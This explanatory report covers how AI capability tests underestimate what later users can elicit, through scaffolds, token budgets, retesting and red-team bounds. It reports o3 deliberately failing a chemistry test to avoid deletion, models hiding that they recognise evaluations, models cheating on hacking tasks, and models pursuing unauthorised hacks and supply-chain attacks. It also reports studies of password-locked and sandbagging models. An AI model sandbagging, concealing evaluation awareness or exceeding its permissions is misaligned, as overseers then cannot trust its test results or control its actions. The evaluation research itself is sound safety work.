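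Some improvements don't exist yet when the test takes place. A tester in 2024 could not have used a coding agent released in 2025, whatever their budget. The developer may also change the model after the test or connect it to new tools. OpenAI treats a significant new feature as a reason to reassess a model if the feature makes the existing report out of date. Google first checks whether a new version is materially more capable, and need not repeat the full assessment if it judges that the risk is still acceptable. These checks are quick, and one run with a poor scaffold could miss an improvement that should have triggered a full assessment.

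### When a model recognises the test

Testers may also underestimate a model because it can tell that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, names sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as the main worry about capability tests.

In one experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying the developers would delete models with high scores. Although nobody had told it to protect itself, the model worked out all the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

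The experiment shows that a model can sandbag, but the researchers had given it a strong reason to, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary tests. In AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which O'Brien cites from the model's system card, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. It mentioned this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who rely on a model's written output to detect this awareness will therefore miss most cases.

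A model that recognises it is being tested does not necessarily score lower. In AISI's hacking tests, all five models sometimes cheated to get a flag, which a model trying to look weak would be unlikely to do. Poor scaffolds and small budgets are currently better-documented causes of low scores than sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. But sandbagging would be more dangerous because a larger budget might not fix it, and it could lower scores most on the most important abilities.

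If a model sandbags, OpenAI can either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or base its decision on a conservative upper estimate from results that are free of sandbagging. O'Brien recommends keeping models' reasoning readable and giving outside testers access to models' internal workings. Developers also need to be careful about using a model to test itself. Both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the software for their own evaluations, a practice that could give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage those evaluations.

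### Strong elicitation makes tests harder to contain

To measure the most a model can do, testers remove its refusals, give it good tools and let it work for a long time. These conditions also make an accident more serious. After OpenAI's models tried to hack Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain such models.

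Government testers have the same problem. In October, AISI described how it had recently changed the security of its evaluations and what work remained. Later that month, it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had, without permission, pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software that others depend on.

Each precaution can make a test less informative. For example, a monitor that blocks suspicious actions may stop an attack that would have succeeded, and the tester will record a failure. Extra security also takes staff time that could have gone into better scaffolds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining sandboxes, blocking and monitoring, which may allow stronger tests than isolation alone. However, testers have more reason to limit tests of more dangerous models, so the largest underestimates could occur for the models that most need accurate estimates.

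### Open weights cannot be recalled

If a developer underestimates what a closed model can do, it can later add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. It can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Those people can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and try new scaffolds for years, and nobody can monitor what they do.

Developers testing a model before an open release therefore have to anticipate much more. OpenAI treats releasing the weights of an existing model as a new deployment that may need its own assessment. Anthropic noted in 2025 that a model with public weights might be unable to pass its tests of resistance to misuse, because fine-tuning easily removes safeguards. The developer would then have to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that the benefits of release outweigh the danger.

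Governments can also test open-weight models, but they cannot recall them once the weights are released. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study published in July, tested a Chinese open-weight model. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. Defenders can use such an assessment to learn what to prepare for, but a preliminary one is likely to understate what users will eventually achieve, especially if the testers have not yet adapted their scaffolds to the model. AISI had not done so for the open-weight models in its July range tests.

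An open release can also weaken other developers' safeguards. Google may count its own model's added risk as low if similarly capable models are already public with few protections. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, although it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. This reasoning is sound if the models are equally capable, but if testers have underestimated the developer's own model, releasing it may add more danger than the developer assumed.

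### Monitoring, restricted access and retesting

Pre-release tests cannot cover everything, so developers also rely on measures after release, such as monitoring, which can reveal uses that no tester thought of. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external use of its models, including all internal use that involves tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

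A developer can monitor only its own systems, and an attacker can divide a job among several accounts or companies. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign only after the attackers had broken into several organisations. Monitoring also means companies read or scan private conversations, which many honest users will dislike. O'Brien cites a US government review that found broad agreement on the need for monitoring but few validated methods.

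Restricting access, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5.2, limits how many people can look for better ways to use a model. But independent researchers and small companies may lose a useful defensive tool, while criminals with stolen API keys may still use the model. Restriction also gains only limited time if open-weight models catch up within months, but even a few months can be valuable if defenders use them to fix the flaws the model finds.

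Retesting addresses the elicitation gap most directly, because testers can run the old model with new scaffolds and larger budgets. In 2025, Anthropic treated six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation as a reason to retest a model, even if its weights had not changed. Its current risk reports cover every public model, but its policy does not require new tests for each report. Rerunning an automated test suite would be cheap at AISI's prices, so staff time is a stronger objection to retesting than cost. Staff who retest an old model have less time for the new one, which is usually more capable.

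A retest is also useful only if the developer acts on the result. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to replace a model with a less capable one if the model crossed a threshold and the company could not put adequate protections in place. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, but does not promise to withdraw the model.

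## How can testers estimate what later users will reach?

Retesting can detect improvements in elicitation only after they exist. A developer deciding whether to release a model must therefore estimate how much further its score could rise. Much of this work is separating failures that other people would soon fix from those that reflect the model's limits.

### Sorting the failures

When GPT-4 was still the obvious model to compare against, METR published example guidelines for estimating what later users will reach. The guidelines are meant to measure what a model could do with a moderate amount of extra elicitation, without requiring testers to do all of that work themselves. Testers need practice tasks for improving the agent and held-out tasks for the final score.

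They first train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and put it in the best scaffold they have. At a minimum, the agent must be able to reason step by step, run commands and manage tasks that are too long for its context window. Testers then run the practice tasks, read the logs of the failures and sort them:

| Type of failure | Example | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would remove it on almost any task | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Correct it, even on the held-out tasks |
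| Real: it has no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then let any later failures count |
| Trade-off: a fix is easy for one task but may do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either correct it everywhere or treat it like a real failure |

METR suggests identifying spurious failures by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the model keeps making it in the same direction. A model that always gives up with most of its budget left has a habit that a reminder in the prompt might change. Poor judgement is harder to fix, as when a model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will need.

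Testers repeat the cycle until they have corrected every spurious failure and dealt with all the major causes of the remaining failures. If new causes keep appearing, they can stop after addressing the five biggest. They then run the held-out tasks and correct any spurious failures in those too. To correct one, they can fix the problem and rerun the task, help the agent past the problem and let it continue, or count the run as a success.

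These choices give testers a lot of discretion, so METR lists warning signs for reviewers. If exclusions and reruns lower the total score, someone may be trying to make the model look weak. A practice score far above the held-out score suggests testers have fitted the agent too closely to the practice tasks. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation.

### A worked example

Suppose testers have 60 practice tasks and 40 held-out tasks. At first the agent solves 24 of the practice tasks. Of the 36 failures, 15 are spurious, 8 are trade-offs and 13 are real. The testers remove the refusals, repair some bugs, tell the agent how many tokens it has left and improve its tools. The agent now solves 39 of the 60 practice tasks, or 65%.

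On the held-out tasks, the agent solves 22 and fails 18. Five of these failures are spurious, four are trade-offs and nine are real. The testers fix the five spurious problems and rerun those tasks, and the agent solves three of them:

(22 + 3) ÷ 40 = 62.5%

This is close to the practice score, so there is no sign of overfitting. The testers could have counted all five spurious failures as successes, for a score of 67.5%. If they had also decided during practice to correct the four trade-offs, and counted those as successes too, the score would have been 77.5%. All three scores follow the guidelines, so readers need to know which option the testers chose.

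The last step is to add a margin for gains after release. Suppose earlier models gained about 10 points in the months after their release. Adding this to the measured score of 62.5% gives a projected score of 72.5%. If the developer classifies models using a 70% threshold, this model exceeds it only when the margin is included.

METR does not say how to calculate a margin. Testers have to declare that their margin is sufficient and that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. They do not have to rule out that another team could try 100 ideas and find one that works. This is a large exception, because users of a popular model do something similar after release, and the margin has to cover whatever they find.

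The sorting can also go out of date. One of METR's examples of a real failure is an agent struggling to compress everything it needs on a long task into its context window. Scaffolds now do this routinely through context compaction. A tester who counted those failures as real would have treated them as a limit of the model, when scaffolds could soon fix them. METR acknowledged that crude scaffolding can cause real failures, and called its recommendations informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

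### Keeping the final score honest

To keep tuning separate from measurement, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends setting aside two to five tasks for close reading, then using 70% to 80% of the benchmark for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. It offers these percentages as a starting point because the number of tasks in each set matters more than its percentage of the benchmark.

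On a small benchmark, this split leaves few tasks for the final measurement. If 25 of 100 tasks are held out and the agent's true score is 50%, the standard error is about √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 25) = 10 percentage points, which is as large as the margin in the example. Running each task several times reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but the held-out tasks may still be unusually easy or hard.

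In July 2025, AISI summarised its checklist for running elicitation experiments. Researchers should establish a baseline, choose their type of analysis, run a pilot and prevent information about the final test from leaking into the tuning. They should fix egregious failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report the techniques that did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

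AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing budget. An expert prompt may therefore be appropriate when testing what a state could do, but not what a novice could do. The summary includes no rule for correcting a score or setting a margin, so the checklist supplements METR's procedure but doesn't replace it.

### Was the budget large enough?

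The slope at the end of a capability curve shows whether the test stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues calculate this slope as

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y(cap) is the score at the full budget and y(cap/2) is the score at half of it. Dividing by log₁₀(2), which is about 0.301, converts the gain from the last doubling into the gain that a tenfold increase would bring at the same pace. Suppose an agent scores 44% with 25 million tokens and 47% with 50 million. Then

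g = (47 − 44) ÷ 0.301 ≈ 10 percentage points

If the trend continued, the agent would score about 57% with 500 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as rising if g is at least 1 point, but when there are few tasks, a single late success can meet that threshold.

A small gain can still mean a steep slope if the budget grew only a little. Raising the TerminalBench budget from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens, a factor of less than 1.4, added 1.3 points on average. At that pace, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points, or about 1 point per tenfold increase. This fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that, at the largest budgets, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench but results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed.

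A flat curve can also mislead if agents stopped before using their full token budget. In runs without feedback, about 34% of TerminalBench attempts used the whole budget, compared with less than 8% on each of the other four benchmarks. The remaining attempts ended early because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. A larger budget alone would have done little for them, but a scaffold that pushed the model to try something different might have helped.

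AISI is working on a related idea, the "minimum informative budget", which is the smallest budget at which a model's reach, the set of tasks it can solve, stops growing. Suppose a model can solve 18 of 50 tasks with 5 million tokens, 26 with 10 million, 31 with 20 million and 31 with 40 million. A budget of 20 million would be enough to show which tasks it can solve, although more tokens might still make it succeed more often. Testers would have to run the model at 40 million to know this, and a newer model might need a larger budget.

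For very long tasks, a token budget large enough to be informative may be too expensive. AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on this benchmark to make progress that earlier models could not.

### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

If testers cannot afford the longest runs, they can try to predict the results from shorter ones. AISI is developing ways to do this but still lists it as an open question. The simplest forecast extends the capability curve, as in the 500-million-token example. Some evidence supports short extensions. The curves on AISI's hacking tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens, and the latest models did score higher with 100 million or more. Longer extensions are riskier because the agent may reach a step it cannot do with any number of tokens.

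Other forecasts estimate how often a model will succeed when given many attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how to predict the success rate over up to 1,000 attempts from 1 to 100 samples per problem, and checks the predictions against 10,000 withheld samples per problem. Prediction is difficult when successes are rare. If an agent has a 1% chance of solving a task, 20 attempts will all fail 82% of the time, but 500 attempts will almost certainly include a success. After 20 failures, a tester cannot tell this task from one the agent can never solve.

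Testers can also save money by ending runs early. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from the start of a run whether it will succeed, using patterns learned from other agents' past runs. On one benchmark, the shortened runs gave almost the same ranking of 16 agents as the full runs, with a rank correlation of 0.991. However, a safety threshold depends on the score rather than the ranking. A predictor trained on agents that rarely recovered from early mistakes might also wrongly predict failure for a new agent that often recovers.

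Cutting unnecessary repeat runs is a safer way to save compute. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a program that stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, once the estimated score is precise or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimates. It requires more data when the success rate seems to be below 1%, since a single rare success may be what the testers are looking for. The program doesn't predict scores at larger budgets, but testers can use the compute it saves for longer runs.

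### Testing elicitation on hidden abilities

Testers usually can't tell whether they have elicited everything a model can do, because they have no independent measure of its full ability. Some researchers have therefore built models with a known hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained strong models to answer like much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

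Fine-tuning worked well when the examples were good. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on one correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on solutions from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many there were.

When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good solutions to train on but could check answers, reinforcement learning often worked too. It worked much less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward. A tester could face the same problem if a model never happens to try an approach it is capable of using.

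*The Elicitation Game* later tested a way of hiding abilities that was harder to undo. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting still recovered the hidden knowledge, but adjusting the model's internal activations did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning and training the model not to refuse recovered the most deeply hidden abilities.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder test, in which the testers did not know which models were deliberately underperforming. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other team spent 160 person-hours on them, relying mainly on prompts, and classified only one of the five correctly. Many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the scores of normal models as much as those of the underperforming ones.

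Fine-tuning again worked much better. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task recovered the full hidden ability of both underperforming models. Training against refusals did not help, unlike in *The Elicitation Game*. Normal models sometimes improved by about 10 points as well, so the testers still classified only two of the five correctly. This is a serious problem for detecting sandbagging, but less so for estimating what users could achieve, because if a normal model improves, its first score was also too low.

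However, the fine-tuned score can be too high. On InterCode-CTF, fine-tuning on one demonstration raised a model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Part of the difference may be because Taylor and colleagues kept the training checkpoint that scored highest on the test itself.

Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning does not show how much a model would gain from tools or scaffolds. Real latent abilities may be harder to recover than ones that researchers hid on purpose. In a small experiment, recovering an ability took two to four times as much data when the model had hidden it from the start of training.

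### Asking outsiders to try

A developer can also find out what its own testers missed by inviting outsiders to try to beat their results. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions in March 2025 to which Palisade Research invited outside teams with AI agents. For the first, Petrov and Volkov chose 20 challenges and expected their own earlier agent to solve about half. It solved 14, but four of the seven competing agents solved 19.

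More effort did not necessarily bring a better result. One of the four best agents had taken about 500 hours to develop and another 17 hours. A third was Palisade's own entry, an ordinary copy of Claude Code with a prompt for hacking challenges. Palisade could therefore have solved 19 of the 20 challenges without outsiders by trying a second agent. The competition also had too few challenges, and was too easy, to separate the best entries.

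The second competition was harder, with 62 challenges. The best agent, CAI, solved 20, which put it in the top tenth of more than 8,000 teams. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 5, because about two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with outside machines, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to do. Many of this agent's failures were probably spurious, in METR's terms. CAI is not always the best choice, since it solved the fewest tasks in the later Cybench comparison by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.

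The prizes cost only $7,500, but that excludes the teams' labour. Recruitment was also difficult. Palisade invited nine startups that build hacking agents, and none accepted, although one joined without a direct invitation. An open competition is unsuitable for an unreleased model that may be dangerous. A developer could instead hold one for a model it has already released, and use the difference between its own score and the winner's to set the margin for the next model.

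### When a test can set an upper limit

Testers may be able to show that a particular group of attackers would not reach a dangerous level of capability with a model, although no test can show that the model will never do something. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers an approach in which the developer hires a red team to play the attackers and get the most it can out of the model. If the red team has more people, skill and resources than the attackers, its best result is an upper limit on theirs. For example, 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber the lone terrorists they stand in for, and each would probably be more skilled.

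The red team works on substitute tasks, so the developer must also argue that anyone who failed these would fail at the real tasks. Even then, the limit applies only to certain people using the methods available at the time. It would be much harder to defend for a state, which may have a larger team and secret techniques.

Future scaffolds weaken the argument because attackers do not have to invent them. Thousands of people with no bad intentions may improve an agent and publish the code, which a lone attacker can download. Redwood Research accepts that a developer probably cannot hire a team to match the work of the whole research community. It proposes forecasting improvements or repeating the test as methods advance, since a new red team can use the same published scaffolds as the attackers.

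Repeated tests leave gaps, though. If a developer tests every six months, a scaffold published the day after a test could be in use for almost half a year before the red team tries it. Repeated testing also works only if the developer can restrict the model after a bad result, which it cannot do once the weights are open or stolen.

The limit can also be wrong if the model performs below its full ability in the red team's tests. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations may not correct this, because the best strategy for a model may differ from the best one for a person. On RE-Bench, for example, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent trained to copy those participants might do worse. Nobody could write good demonstrations of abilities beyond those of human experts, and the password experiments suggest that poor demonstrations recover much less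 of a model's ability.

### Checking the estimates against later results

Most checks of these methods compare a shortcut with a fuller version of the same test, or compare a recovered ability with one the researchers had hidden. These checks don't show whether a margin chosen before release was large enough to cover the gains from scaffolds that people wrote a year later.

METR proposed two ways to check an estimate. Another team can try to improve the score significantly, or testers can wait and compare their projection with what agents later achieve. Palisade's first competition resembled the first check and showed that the initial estimate had been far too low. But the teams could use different models, so missed elicitation may explain only part of the gap.

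A developer could make the second comparison from its own records. Suppose it had projected scores for ten released models, and users later exceeded four of the projections, by 3, 5, 8 and 12 points. Adding 8 points to the margin would have covered nine of the ten models. Ten models is a small sample, though, and a new kind of model, such as o1 in 2024, could gain far more than its predecessors. METR had no such record when it published its guidelines, because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.
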